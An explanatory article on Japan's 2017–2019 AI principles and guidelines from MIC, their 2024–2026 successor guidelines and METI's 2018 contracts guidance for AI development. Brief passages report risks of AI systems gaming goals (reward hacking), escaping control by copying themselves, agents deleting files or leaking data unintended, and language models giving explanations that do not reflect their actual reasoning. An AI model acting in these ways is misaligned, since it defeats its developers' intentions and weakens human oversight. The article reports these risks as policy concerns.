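# Japan's AI Utilization Guidelines and METI's contract guidelines on AI and data, 2018–2019

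## From guidance for AI developers to draft principles for AI users, 2016–2018

In 2018 and 2019, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose remit includes telecommunications, and its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published guidance for organisations that use or buy artificial intelligence (AI). The guidance is soft law, meaning that the ministries hope people will follow it, but ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. MIC's guidance came from the Conference toward AI Network Society (the Conference), a group of experts from industry and academia that MIC set up in October 2016 to advise it on the social, economic, ethical and legal issues around AI.

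Most of the AI that the Conference had in mind works by machine learning. A developer gives software a large set of examples, such as X-ray images that doctors have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The resulting trained model can then produce outputs for new images. Some systems also continue learning from the data they receive in use, which is why the Conference, after starting with guidance for developers, also wrote guidance for users.

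### The guidelines for developers

Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communications technology at Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, distributed a one-page document, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which listed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. She proposed that the G7 countries lead international discussion of a non-binding framework for AI research and development. The other countries agreed to this discussion, as the MIC official Yukiko Tsuchiya reported in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), but they did not adopt the eight principles.

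The Conference took over the work from an earlier MIC study group. It consulted the public on a list of issues at the turn of the year, held an international symposium in Tokyo in March 2017, and consulted again on a full draft in June and July, according to the draft of its Report 2017, *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017). The result was the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions (the 2017 R&D guidelines), which MIC announced on 28 July in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

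Between 2016 and 2017, the eight principles became nine. Under the new one, collaboration, which was listed first, developers should attend to whether their systems can connect and work with others. The Conference intended it to promote AI's benefits. Six principles mainly limit risks: transparency (whether someone can check a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments), controllability, safety, security, privacy, and ethics, which here means respect for human dignity and individual autonomy. The last two, user assistance and accountability, are meant to make AI more acceptable to the people who deal with it. The wording also softened, from "ensuring controllability" by humans in 2016 to having developers "pay attention to" it in 2017.

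Much of the criticism in the two consultations was about chilling effects. The list of issues had suggested that an independent body could assess information that developers volunteered and certify that their AI met the principles. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE) warned in January 2017 that such third-party schemes might discourage developers and impede innovation. The Conference answered the same objection in MIC's table of main comments and replies, *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, by deleting the item so that nobody would mistake it for a plan to make certification compulsory.

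Commenters also asked what counted as AI. The Conference had meant to leave the term undefined because researchers disagree about it. It now defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge, and an AI system as any system containing such software, for example a robot. This definition covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks humans can, which drew a second round of objections. Critics argued that such AI was a long way off and that covering it now would restrict the freedom of research. A minority of the Conference's members agreed. The majority kept the definition, arguing that experts disagreed about the timing, that there was no clear boundary between specialised and general AI, and that the guidelines were not binding.

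Some people wanted researchers exempted from the guidelines. The Conference refused because research and development are now done together, but it excluded work done in closed spaces such as laboratories and secure sandboxes (isolated test environments). A commenter in the second consultation said that university laboratories can rarely disconnect from the network completely. The draft reply, in MIC's table of comments and responses for that round, *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, was that the guidelines did not restrict networked research and that a sandbox closed by software would count as closed.

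One commenter made a more basic complaint to MIC, that the controllability principle was hard to achieve because it was not clear that anyone could stop an AI system safely. The commenter thought a principle for making the remaining risk socially acceptable would be more useful. The Conference replied that its principles set no standard to meet, and that developers should attend to controllability as far as their technology allows and account for what they did, including the limits of their control. This answer is consistent, but it does not dispute the commenter's doubt about stopping AI systems safely, and it shifts the principle towards candour about what developers have done.

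### Why users, and which users

Two of the comments from early 2017 concerned guidance for AI users. One was that developers cannot contain the risks alone, so users need guidance too. The other was that this guidance should address only businesses and leave consumers to the market. The Conference took up the first suggestion and responded to the second by promising to consider the different kinds of user.

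The Conference's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* of 17 July 2018 (the 2018 draft principles) start from the fact that a learning system can change after delivery. For example, if a customer trains a delivered system further on its own records, a year later the system may give different outputs from those the developer tested. The developer did not choose those records and may never have seen them, so it cannot answer for everything the system now does. This argument has less force for a model that its developer freezes before delivery. However, a user can still apply a frozen model to a task it was not meant for, and several of the principles address that.

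The Conference used scenarios to develop the principles. The case studies in its *報告書2018（案）* (2018), an overview of the draft Report 2018, cover fully automated driving, medical diagnosis, personnel evaluation and recruitment, insurance, and public administration. The Conference sorted the problems it found under nine headings, such as safety, data and the division of roles between people and AI, and matched each principle to one or two headings.

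"User" covered too many people to carry a single set of expectations, so the Conference divided the term:

- A developer carries out the research and development of AI systems.
- An AI service provider supplies AI services to others as a business, or supplies updates and further training for AI systems.
- A business user uses AI in its work without supplying it to others as a service.
- A consumer user is any other end user.
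- An indirect user receives a service that an end user provides with the help of AI.
- A data provider supplies data for the training of other people's AI systems.
- A third party is someone whose rights or interests are at stake in another person's use of AI.

In the principles, "users" means AI service providers, business users and consumer users. One person or firm can hold several roles at once.

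In the Conference's example of a driverless taxi, the car's manufacturer is a developer. If it keeps supplying updates or further training after the sale, it is also an AI service provider, and the principles for users apply to it too. The taxi company is an AI service provider because it uses the cars to sell rides. The passenger is an end user. A pedestrian injured by the taxi is a third party because they did not use the AI.

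Under the safety principle, users who run AI in a field like driving should inspect, repair and update it as necessary, and decide in advance what they will do if it causes harm. Read literally, that includes a passenger in a self-driving taxi, who can do none of this. The Conference addressed this problem under the principle of proper utilization, suggesting that each user's role should depend on the ability and knowledge that can be expected of them and on how easily they can take the measures needed. The taxi company would therefore inspect the system, the company and the manufacturer would share the work of updating it, and the passenger would have very little to do. The company should also keep enough of the system's inputs and outputs for investigators to find the cause of an accident, and should give pedestrians some account of its use of AI.

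In the Conference's medical example, a developer offers an AI service over the cloud, and a doctor uses it to treat a patient. The doctor is the end user. The patient, unlike the passenger, is an indirect user, who may never see the software or know that it played a part. A loan applicant is in the same position when a bank screens applications with AI. The Conference named indirect users separately under accountability because they have a lot at stake in the output of a system they can neither inspect nor switch off.

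### The ten draft principles

The Conference said its principles were meant to promote benefits, mitigate risks and foster trust. The first three principles on its list mainly concern benefits, the next five risks and the last two trust. The boundaries are open to interpretation. In 2017, for example, transparency had counted as a risk principle.

| Principle | What the addressees should do | Addressees | Main aim |
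|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proper utilization | Use AI within a proper scope and in a proper manner, with a proper division of roles between humans and AI and among users | All users | Promoting benefits |
| 2. Data quality | Attend to the quality of the data from which AI learns | All users; data providers | Promoting benefits |
| 3. Collaboration | Attend to how AI systems and services work together; bear in mind that networking can cause or amplify risks | First part: AI service providers, business users, data providers. Second part: all users | Promoting benefits |
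| 4. Safety | Take care that AI does not harm life, body or property through actuators (parts that turn signals into movement) or other devices | All users | Mitigating risks |
| 5. Security | Attend to the security of AI | All users; data providers | Mitigating risks |
| 6. Privacy | Take care that the use of AI does not infringe anyone's privacy | All users; data providers | Mitigating risks |
| 7. Human dignity and individual autonomy | Respect both when using AI | All users | Mitigating risks |
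| 8. Fairness | Take care that AI's judgments do not discriminate unfairly against individuals | AI service providers, business users, data providers | Mitigating risks |
| 9. Transparency | Attend to whether inputs and outputs can be verified and judgments explained | AI service providers, business users | Fostering trust |
| 10. Accountability | Make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders, including consumer users and indirect users | AI service providers, business users | Fostering trust |

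The last three principles do not address consumers, but the Conference gave them guidance under other principles. Under privacy, for instance, it suggested that consumers should not let excessive empathy with AI, such as a pet robot, lead them to carelessly give it confidential information.

Few governments had written AI principles at the time. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) gathered 27 sets of AI principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* and counted four from governments, including MIC's texts of 2017 and 2018.

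The choice of soft law met opposition in Japan. MIC's *報告書２０１８（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, the table of comments on the draft Report 2018, includes one arguing that ad hoc soft law is unpredictable and deters investors, and that if the state wants to regulate AI, it should legislate and set clear conditions. The Conference's draft reply was that AI was in its infancy and that legislating now might stifle it, so shared good practice and non-binding guidance were the better way to reach a consensus. The reply addresses the risk of legislating too early but not the commenter's concern about predictability.

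### Collaboration and the risks of networked AI

The principle of collaboration is unusual among the ten. The Conference thought of AI mainly as something that people would connect, and it expected much of the benefit to come from the connections. It expected single systems on the internet to give way to systems that cooperate with one another, and later to networks that work together with the human body and brain. The first half of the principle therefore concerns interoperability and common standards for data formats and protocols.

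The second half concerns the risks of the same connections, and the Conference gave six examples. Trouble in one system may spread to all the others. Systems may fail to coordinate. Their interactions may grow too complicated for anyone to analyse, so that nobody can verify a decision. A few AI systems may gain so much influence that their judgments put firms and individuals at a disadvantage. Privacy may suffer as information passes between fields and collects in one AI. AI may also act in unexpected ways.

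Loss of control also appears as a risk of connecting one's own AI to other systems. In 2017 the Conference had described how an attack or a fault could make one system difficult or impossible to control and cause the systems connected to it to fail as well. Its draft replies that year also mentioned systems that formally meet their goal while defeating the developer's intention (reward hacking), and AI that escapes control by copying itself.

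A fleet of driverless taxis illustrates the networking risks. Two cars may merge badly if they fail to negotiate, and a hacker who gets into one car may reach others through the network. In 2018, a commenter called both scenarios unrealistic and wanted them removed. The Conference kept them, arguing that it should consider uses that were not yet feasible.

Another commenter wanted the whole principle deleted, arguing that firms should be free to build closed systems to set themselves apart from competitors and that the ability to disconnect was what needed attention. The Conference replied that the principle obliged nobody to connect and that everyone could decide whether to join a network and when to leave it. It also declined to move the networking risks under safety, because some of them involve no physical device. The commenter had the stronger argument, because users who are free to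 leave a network may still be technically unable to leave it cleanly, and none of the points the Conference listed under collaboration in July 2018 covers that problem.

### What the Conference left open

The Conference listed points for discussion under each principle. Most say that users "may be expected to" do something, and quite a few are questions. The hardest question is when a human must decide. Where human judgment is necessary and possible, as in medicine, people may be expected to decide whether and how to use the AI's output. The Conference offered only example criteria for deciding when human judgment is necessary: the rights, interests and wishes of those affected, the AI's reliability compared with a human's, the time available, and the ability one can expect of the user.

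These criteria can conflict. A doctor reading a scan usually has time to disagree with the software. When a driverless taxi is about to hit someone, the stakes are just as high but there is no time, and handing control to a human at that moment could make things worse. The Conference did not rank the criteria. It asked what people should watch for when a machine is due to pass control to a human, but did not answer the question.

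The Conference also left open when, and to what extent, AI judgments should be explainable. It thought AI service providers and business users might have to ensure explainability, especially in medicine, personnel evaluation, recruitment and lending. It noted that deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, predicts accurately but is hard to explain. The most accurate system may therefore be unable to provide reasons in the fields where people most want them. The Conference added a note that the principle does not call for disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data.

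Some commenters would have gone further and accepted black-box AI. One of them argued to MIC that the law already protects trade secrets, so opacity in AI should not be treated as a risk. The Conference replied, convincingly, that the holder of a trade secret knows what the secret is, whereas even the person who runs a deep learning system may be unable to tell why it reached a result. After an accident, this can make it impossible for anyone to find the cause.

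The Conference also asked how far users must check training data for bias and representativeness, and who should act against AI that manipulates people's decisions and emotions. It promised to work out the details for each type of user, which resulted in the guidelines of August 2019.

METI was meanwhile addressing a different problem, the contracts between firms that commission AI software or trade data and the firms they deal with.

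## What the 2019 guidelines asked businesses to do, and what replaced them

On 29 March 2019, the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven principles that an expert council had drafted for the Cabinet Office. They cover human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The government addressed them mainly to legislators and public administrators. It expected developers and businesses to write and follow their own principles for developing and using AI, consistent with the Social Principles.

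The Conference's *AI Utilization Guidelines* of 9 August 2019 (the 2019 guidelines) are a manual for firms that are writing such principles and need to know what fairness or transparency would require in practice. The Conference kept the ten principles of its 2018 draft, with changes, and added a commentary on each, an annex of example measures, and tables showing when in a project each point matters. It wrote mainly for AI service providers and business users, and included advice to consumers only for reference.

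### The link to the OECD

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, and in June G20 ministers adopted principles drawn from it. The Conference said that Japanese experts had contributed greatly to the OECD's draft and that the Recommendation was therefore consistent with Japan's own principles.

According to the Conference's draft Report 2019, *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), two Conference members, Osamu Sudo and Susumu Hirano, sat on the OECD's expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The Japanese experts presented the 2017 R&D guidelines and the 2018 draft principles to the group. Shortly before the last meeting, members of the Conference's study group on AI governance discussed the OECD's draft with its secretariat at a workshop in Tokyo.

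This is the Conference's account of its own influence, and the consistency between its principles and the OECD's is weak evidence for it. The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The European Commission's expert group had listed much the same things in April 2019. None of the OECD's five matches collaboration, the Conference's most distinctive principle, which concerns connecting AI systems and would have been a better sign of borrowing. Japan evidently took part in the drafting, but it is unclear how different the text would have been without Japan.

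### What changed between 2018 and 2019

The names and order of the ten principles stayed the same, but the Conference changed who they protect and who should follow them.

The Conference saw no need for separate guidance on indirect users, such as a doctor's patients or a bank's loan applicants, so it stopped treating them as a separate class and counted them as third parties. They lost little, because the commentary on accountability includes third parties among those to whom a business owes information and explanations.

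Fairness now covers groups as well as individuals. The draft that the Conference prepared for public comment in June 2019 still mentioned only individuals. The addition matters because a firm that can defend each rejection of a female applicant may still reject women far more often than men, and this disparity is visible only when someone compares the groups.

Accountability previously applied to AI service providers and business users. It now applies to all users, although the Conference expects consumers to do only what suits their knowledge and ability. The Conference also defined accountability more strictly, requiring that someone be identifiable as responsible, properly explain the decision to the people affected, and compensate them where necessary.

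Profiling, in which AI infers things about a person from data, moved from privacy to human dignity and individual autonomy. This makes sense because several of the harms listed in the Conference's annex do not depend on a leak of personal data. For example, AI may underrate someone because it looks at only a few of their traits, or judge them by the record of a group they resemble.

A new point under transparency is that public bodies should make AI decisions explainable, in keeping with the rule of law and due process. The Conference suggested that they involve minorities in designing the algorithm, explain the policy choices behind it, and sign contracts that limit what the developer may keep secret.

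The Conference also added a seventh example of networking risk, that competition and control in a market may break down if many AI systems make the same judgment or act in the same way. It now distinguished business users who run an AI system themselves from those who only use one. Those who only use one may know little more about AI than a consumer, so the Conference expected them at least to ask the developer or provider promptly for a fix when one is needed.

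### How a business was meant to use the guidelines

The Conference asked firms to start by choosing which of the ten principles mattered for their purpose and setting, and did not expect every user to follow them all. A company that wants AI to screen job applications, for instance, would probably choose fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and proper utilization. It could leave out safety, which concerns physical harm through machinery and other devices.

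The second step is to look up when each point arises. For users who run AI themselves, the Conference divided a project into planning, building the AI, putting it into a larger system, deployment, and operation. One table shows which of the four phases after planning each point applies to, and a shorter table does the same for consumers. For the screening company, the representativeness of its data matters in all four phases, and it should keep logs of inputs and outputs from the time it puts the AI into a larger system. Explainability is marked only for the building phase, when the company can still choose an interpretable model. The June draft also marked the fairness points only for building. The Conference extended them to the later phases in August, which is sensible for systems that keep learning.

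Finally, the company picks measures from the annex. To make decisions explainable, it could choose an interpretable model, apply techniques that show which features drove a prediction, record where its training data came from, or vary the inputs slightly and see how the outputs change. The Conference let the company decide how many of these to adopt.

### When a human should decide

In 2018, the Conference gave four example criteria for when a human must review an AI judgment: the interests and wishes of those affected, the AI's reliability, the time available and the user's ability. In 2019, it added a fifth, how much protection the matter needs. As an illustration, it contrasted a human handling individual applications with AI processing them in bulk.

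Under the fairness principle, the Conference added further reasons for human review, which apply when the future is hard to predict statistically, when the people affected need a convincing reason, or when the training data contain social bias that could lead to discrimination. Personnel decisions can meet all these conditions. The Conference still did not rank the criteria, so if a firm's AI is more reliable than its staff but the decisions affect people's livelihoods, the firm has to decide which criterion matters more.

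The Conference recognised that people reviewing an AI's judgments may reach a point where they can't be expected to depart from them, which would leave human review with little value. To address this, it recommended settling in advance which items the human must judge, on the basis of explanations from an explainable AI. A recruiter, for example, might have to assess an applicant's work experience personally instead of approving an overall score. This gives the reviewer a definite task, but it depends on the explanations being accurate. The Conference also recommended checking the AI's output with a second AI, or altering the input to see how the system reacts.

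The Conference also answered a question it had left open in 2018, about machines that hand control to a human. It must be clear in advance who is responsible before, during and after the handover, and the AI service provider should explain the conditions for it and train the user where necessary.

Human review also affects what a business should tell the public. If AI judgments directly affect consumers or third parties, the business should publish a usage policy and answer enquiries about it. If the effect on their rights or interests may be serious, it should notify them without waiting to be asked. The policy might state that the business uses AI, how and for what purpose, what the risks are, and whom to contact. Publication is optional but still desirable if AI only provides analysis to support human thinking, or if it drafts a decision and a human actually makes the final one.

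Under that last condition, a bank whose staff approve every AI recommendation on loans does not qualify for the exception, even though a human is in the process. But an outsider would have trouble finding out that the staff approve everything, and the bank itself decides whether its review is genuine.

### The fairness criteria and an error in the annex

The annex is at its most technical on fairness. The Conference advised firms to name the sensitive attribute, such as gender, choose a criterion of fairness, and build it into the learning algorithm as a constraint. It offered three criteria for groups:

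- Unawareness means removing the sensitive attribute from the data. The annex includes a warning that other items can differ between men and women and bring the bias back.
- Demographic parity means that the model selects the same proportion of each group.
- Equalized odds, in the annex's main text, means that the rate of error relative to the actual results does not depend on the sensitive attribute.

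A footnote illustrates the criteria with hiring, but it describes equalized odds differently. In its version, a firm only has to match the distribution of predicted hires between men and women to the distribution in the real data. A model can pass this test and still be much worse at recognising suitable women than suitable men. In the following invented case, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model tries to predict whom the firm's recruiters hired.

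| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Actually hired | 50 | 30 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 30 |
| Selected and actually hired | 45 | 15 |
| True positive rate (share of those hired whom the model selects) | 45/50 = 90% | 15/30 = 50% |
| False positive rate (share of those not hired whom the model selects) | 5/50 = 10% | 15/70 = 21% |
| Wrong predictions among all applicants | 10% | 30% |

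The model selects 50 men and 30 women, the same numbers as the recruiters did, so it satisfies the footnote but not the main text, because its errors are three times as frequent for women. It also fails the standard definition, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016 and which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A firm that relied on the footnote would call this model fair, although it rejects half of the women the recruiters hired and only a tenth of the men.

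Even the correct definition is limited here because it treats the recruiters' past decisions as the truth. A model that copied all of them would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it would satisfy equalized odds while repeating any discrimination in those decisions. It would fail demographic parity because it would select 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Whether such a model counts as fair therefore depends on the criterion. The Conference told firms to choose one in light of the social context but did not say which criterion suits hiring.

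### Trade-offs and voluntary compliance

The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019), a tentative English translation, acknowledges that the Conference's principles can conflict and includes a diagram of the conflicts. Protecting privacy may lower accuracy because it removes distinctive data. Explainability may also lower accuracy, and it raises costs and concerns about security and privacy. Removing bias can distort the data and make predictions worse, while making the data representative may require collecting more personal information. Extensive logs help investigators after an accident, but they are expensive and a hacker may steal them.

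The Conference asked users to consider these conflicts when choosing their measures, but gave no method for resolving them. This is defensible in a text for every industry, since a hospital and a music service should not strike the same balance. However, it also lets a firm justify almost any balance by pointing to the diagram.

One objection is that businesses choose their own duties and face no sanction if they neglect them. The Conference replied that if businesses take care voluntarily, consumers and third parties will come to trust AI, trust will create demand, and the care will add value to the businesses' services.

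This may work where customers can see how careful a firm is and take their business elsewhere. It works less well for the people the Conference had just reclassified as third parties. A job applicant rarely chooses an employer for its screening software, and a pedestrian has no say in which driverless taxis use the street. A careless firm may also benefit from the trust that careful firms have earned. The Conference seems to have recognized some of these problems, because its draft report recommended making self-assessment easier and studying ways for third parties to assess AI. Two years earlier, it had deleted a similar idea from its guidance for developers.

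### Evidence that businesses used the principles

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, referred to the Conference's drafts in its February 2019 AI strategy. The Conference reported in the 2019 guidelines that more and more companies were publishing AI principles, and that in at least one case a policy on handling AI had helped to win approval from a company's internal ethics committee.

Later evidence comes from the company profiles in the guidelines that replaced the 2019 ones. MIC and METI's slides, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), list updated profiles of NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data for the 2026 edition. The updates cover topics such as risk analysis, stronger internal organisation and revised rules. New profiles describe IBM's Responsible Technology Board and the certification of Amazon Web Services under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

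All this is good evidence that large firms have set up procedures, but much weaker evidence that they have changed what they do. Showing that would require cases in which a firm withdrew a system, corrected a biased model or compensated someone because of the principles. It is also hard to credit the 2019 guidelines in particular, because the same firms had the Social Principles, the OECD's principles and international standards to follow.

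### The AI Guidelines for Business

By 2022 Japanese businesses had three sets of guidelines to consult: MIC's from 2017 and 2019, and METI's on AI governance. After the government's AI Strategy Council reviewed the issues in May 2023, the two ministries merged the three into the AI Guidelines for Business. They consulted the public from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and published version 1.0 on 19 April, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 概要* (2024). The Conference still approves updates on MIC's side.

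The merged guidelines address AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. The last two correspond roughly to the AI service provider and business user of 2019. The guidelines no longer address consumers, and class them as non-business users along with people who are only affected by AI, such as job applicants and patients. The indirect users of 2018 are therefore now in the same class as consumers. Data providers have no guidance of their own either, and the ministries cover the supply of data through guidance for the businesses that receive it.

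MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), the annex to the current version, again sets out ten common principles. Safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability kept their own headings. Proper utilization and data quality are now points under safety, and dignity and autonomy come under a human-centric principle. Collaboration, formerly a separate principle, is now only a point about interoperability under innovation. The other three principles, education, fair competition and innovation, have counterparts in the Social Principles.

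Businesses are also still expected to choose their own measures, but the rule for choosing is clearer. Under a risk-based approach, a firm's effort should match how serious and how likely a harm is. This gives firms somewhat less room to pick only the duties they like, although compliance is still voluntary.

### AI agents and the 2025 law

Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, is the first to define AI agents, as AI systems that sense their environment and act autonomously to achieve a particular goal. One example in the annex is an airline's agent that suggests a destination, checks for free seats and makes the booking. The ministries warn that an agent may order goods or delete files without anyone intending it. It may also send internal data to outsiders, and its connections to many other systems give attackers more ways in.

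The ministries advise providers to give an agent only the permissions it needs, restrict the tools it can connect to, and include a way for humans to intervene. They advise business users to regularly check the record of what the agent has done. At a February 2026 meeting of METI's expert panel, one suggestion had been to limit permissions and isolate the environment in which an agent runs. Another opinion was that definitions and specific risks should wait until later years. The ministries covered agents but mentioned "agentic AI" only briefly, postponing a full treatment.

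Agents make two of the Conference's old problems harder. The first is giving humans enough time to decide. In a footnote to the annex, the ministries concede that human monitoring alone may not keep up with fast interactions between AI systems, and they suggest studying ways for AI systems to monitor one another. The second is keeping reviewers from merely following the AI. The earlier remedy relied on the AI's explanations, but the ministries now caution that the reasons a large language model gives for its output are plausible reasons, not a description of how it reached its decision, so a reviewer who relies on them may be no better off than one who has none.

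The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, reasoning that technical properties alone cannot determine whether an output is discriminatory. As the hiring example shows, that is a better starting point than the 2019 annex's.

Parliament has meanwhile passed a law on AI, commonly called the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It did not make the guidelines binding. According to *日本の AI 法制*, an August 2026 newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. The government's AI Strategy Headquarters issued further guidelines under Article 13 in December 2025. The law firm warns companies against concluding that they need do nothing, because these guidelines and version 1.2, still the latest in August 2026, fill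 in what the Act leaves out. In its second basic plan for AI, of 14 July 2026, the government promises to keep the whole arrangement, including the Act, under review.

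## Contracts for building AI software

METI published its Contract Guidelines on Utilization of AI and Data (the contract guidelines) on 15 June 2018. When a business commissions AI from another firm, the two must agree on what the business is paying for, who may reuse the results and who is liable if the software fails. The contract guidelines address these questions, whereas MIC's guidelines concern how a business treats the people its AI affects. The contract guidelines are soft law and have an AI Section, on software, and a Data Section, on data that firms supply or share.

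METI described the drafting of the guidelines in its slides *「AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン」の公表について* (2019). An expert panel under Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo met three times between December 2017 and March 2018. Its members included people from Toyota, AI start-ups and industry federations. A working group, mostly lawyers, wrote the text in five meetings that were generally closed to the public. Firms brought the group six cases about data and five about AI for advice, and it based the guidelines on its discussions of them.

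### Why ordinary software contracts did not fit

Suppose a manufacturer of metal parts wants software that detects scratches on its parts from photographs. The vendor will train a model on the manufacturer's photographs of good and defective parts, and neither side knows in advance how well it will work. With conventional software, the two sides first write down what the program must do, and the vendor then writes rules to carry that out. If the program fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty step.

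The AI Section of METI's guidelines, *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン AI編* (2018), describes features of AI development that affect these contracts. A model generalises from limited examples. One trained on factory photographs to detect scratches may therefore miss a rare kind that the photographs did not include, or perform poorly when the lighting changes. If accuracy is too low, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the photographs, the training settings or a bug. The results also depend heavily on the know-how of both parties, and both want to reuse the dataset and the model because they are valuable.

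Taichi Kakinuma, a lawyer who sat on both the panel and the working group, wrote STORIA's *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, a commentary on the AI Section. He writes that the customer's and vendor's business and technical staff are often eager to start, but talks stop as soon as the customer's legal department joins. Its lawyers ask for the guarantees, acceptance tests and liability for defects that they get in any other software contract, and the vendor refuses.

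METI conceded in a footnote that conventional software can also behave unpredictably on new inputs, so AI software differs only in degree. It also warned firms against treating "AI" as a magic word in negotiations. The technical uncertainty is a reason to discuss who bears the risk, and the parties can still assign that risk to the vendor for a suitable price.

### Four stages and three ways out

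METI's main proposal was to split a project into stages with separate agreements, so that neither side commits to a finished model before there is evidence that one is possible.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Agreement | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The manufacturer hands over some photographs that it can easily supply, and the vendor judges whether a model is feasible | Confidentiality agreement | Stop if there is no realistic prospect |
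| Proof of concept | The vendor trains a trial model and reports on its accuracy, perhaps after a test in the factory | Verification agreement | Stop, repeat the trial or go on |
| Development | The vendor trains the model that the factory will use | Software development agreement | Accept the model and decide whether to train it further |
| Additional training | The same vendor or another one trains the model on new photographs | Maintenance, support or new development agreement | Depends on the agreement |

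METI supplied model agreements for the first three stages. It left the fourth open because the arrangements vary too much.

The assessment covers the manufacturer's needs as well as the technology. METI observed that many customers arrive with little more than a wish to "introduce AI". The manufacturer has to decide what problem it wants to solve and what would count as success, such as fewer scratched parts reaching its buyers. The vendor can help, but it does not know the manufacturer's business or what data the manufacturer has. This work can take months, and the vendor may charge for it.

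A model trained on clean photographs may lose accuracy among the dust and reflections of a real production line, a problem METI took from a similar case. The manufacturer therefore wants a proof of concept on the line before paying for development. The vendor fears that the manufacturer will simply keep the trial model. METI suggested that the vendor provide the model as confidential information and permit its use only for evaluation.

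Kakinuma considers the number of stages unimportant, and would merge or subdivide them according to the size of the project. The stages matter because they let both sides stop before they lose more money. But after paying for a successful trial, the manufacturer has to negotiate again with the one vendor that knows its photographs, and that vendor can now ask for more. METI recommended thinking about rights in the later stages from the start, and mentioned a promise to try to conclude the development agreement, though such a promise does not fix the price. A master agreement for the whole project would protect the manufacturer better, but METI thought the administrative cost was often too high for small projects.

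### Paying for work or for a result

Japanese law provides two main types of contract for building AI software. Under a contract for work (*ukeoi*), the vendor must deliver a finished result and is liable for its defects. Under a quasi-mandate (*jun-inin*), the vendor must do the work with the care of a competent professional but does not have to achieve a particular result.

METI considered the quasi-mandate a better fit at every stage. The assessment and the proof of concept test whether a model is possible, so there is no finished product to promise. The development stage does produce one, but the parties can seldom write a full specification or acceptance test when they sign, and nobody can rule out odd behaviour on new inputs. Additional training improves a model without aiming at a fixed end product.

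A vendor under a quasi-mandate can still be liable, and Kakinuma gives the example of one that delivers late because of a mistake that a vendor of ordinary skill would not have made. But if the vendor works competently and the model turns out useless, the manufacturer usually bears the cost. Kakinuma reports that customers at seminars most often ask whether they really have to spend a large sum without any assurance of performance.

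A vendor can still promise a level of performance on test data, which both sides can check. For example, with invented figures, the manufacturer might set aside 2,000 photographs that the vendor may not use for training, 200 of them showing scratched parts. The vendor could then promise that the model will flag at least 190 of the 200 scratched parts (95%) and at most 36 of the 1,800 good ones (2%).

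The vendor's promise covers only the model's performance in the test. If the factory makes 100,000 parts a month and 1% have scratches, a model that performs as well as it did in the test will miss 50 scratched parts every month and reject 1,980 good ones. If the factory's camera is worse than the one used for the test, the model may do worse without the vendor breaking its promise. The value of the promise therefore depends on how closely the test photographs resemble those taken on the production line. METI thought that the manufacturer should normally prepare the test photographs at its own expense, since only the manufacturer knows which failures would hurt its business.

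The parties can tie payment to the test in two ways. The vendor can guarantee the result, in which case METI would treat the agreement as a contract for work. Or the parties can choose a results-based quasi-mandate, under which the manufacturer owes the fee only if the model passes. If the model fails, the vendor goes unpaid, but the failure alone does not breach the contract. This is a good compromise for a manufacturer that mainly fears paying for nothing, but it is less useful to one that has already promised its customers an automated inspection line.

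The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), which had a representative on METI's panel, objected to the draft's passage on test data. It doubted that early-stage data could be used to measure the final model, and wanted METI to mention the technical conditions under which a promise holds. In the final text, METI specified that it meant new test data prepared for the development stage. This answers the first point, but firms still have to write the conditions, such as lighting and camera distance, into their own agreements.

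### Who owns which part

The next dispute is over the model itself. The manufacturer argues that its photographs and money made the model possible. The vendor replies that its own skill turned the photographs into a model. Both are right, and METI's first step was to break the product into parts.

| Part | In the example | Position if the parties agree nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Photographs of parts | Some photographs have copyright; otherwise whoever has access may generally use them |
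| Training dataset | Photographs with the scratches labelled | Copyright only if the selection or structure is creative |
| Training program | Code that runs the training, often with open-source libraries | Copyright in the vendor's own code usually belongs to the vendor |
| Learned parameters | The numbers that training produces | Probably no copyright; whoever has access may use them |
| Inference program | Code that applies the parameters to a new photograph | Copyright usually belongs to the vendor; a patent is possible |
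| Know-how | The vendor's training methods; the manufacturer's knowledge of which marks matter | Protection only as a trade secret or a patentable invention |

METI used "trained model" to mean the inference program together with the learned parameters. Some firms also include the dataset and the training program, so an agreement that gives the manufacturer "the trained model" can lead to a dispute over what the manufacturer receives.

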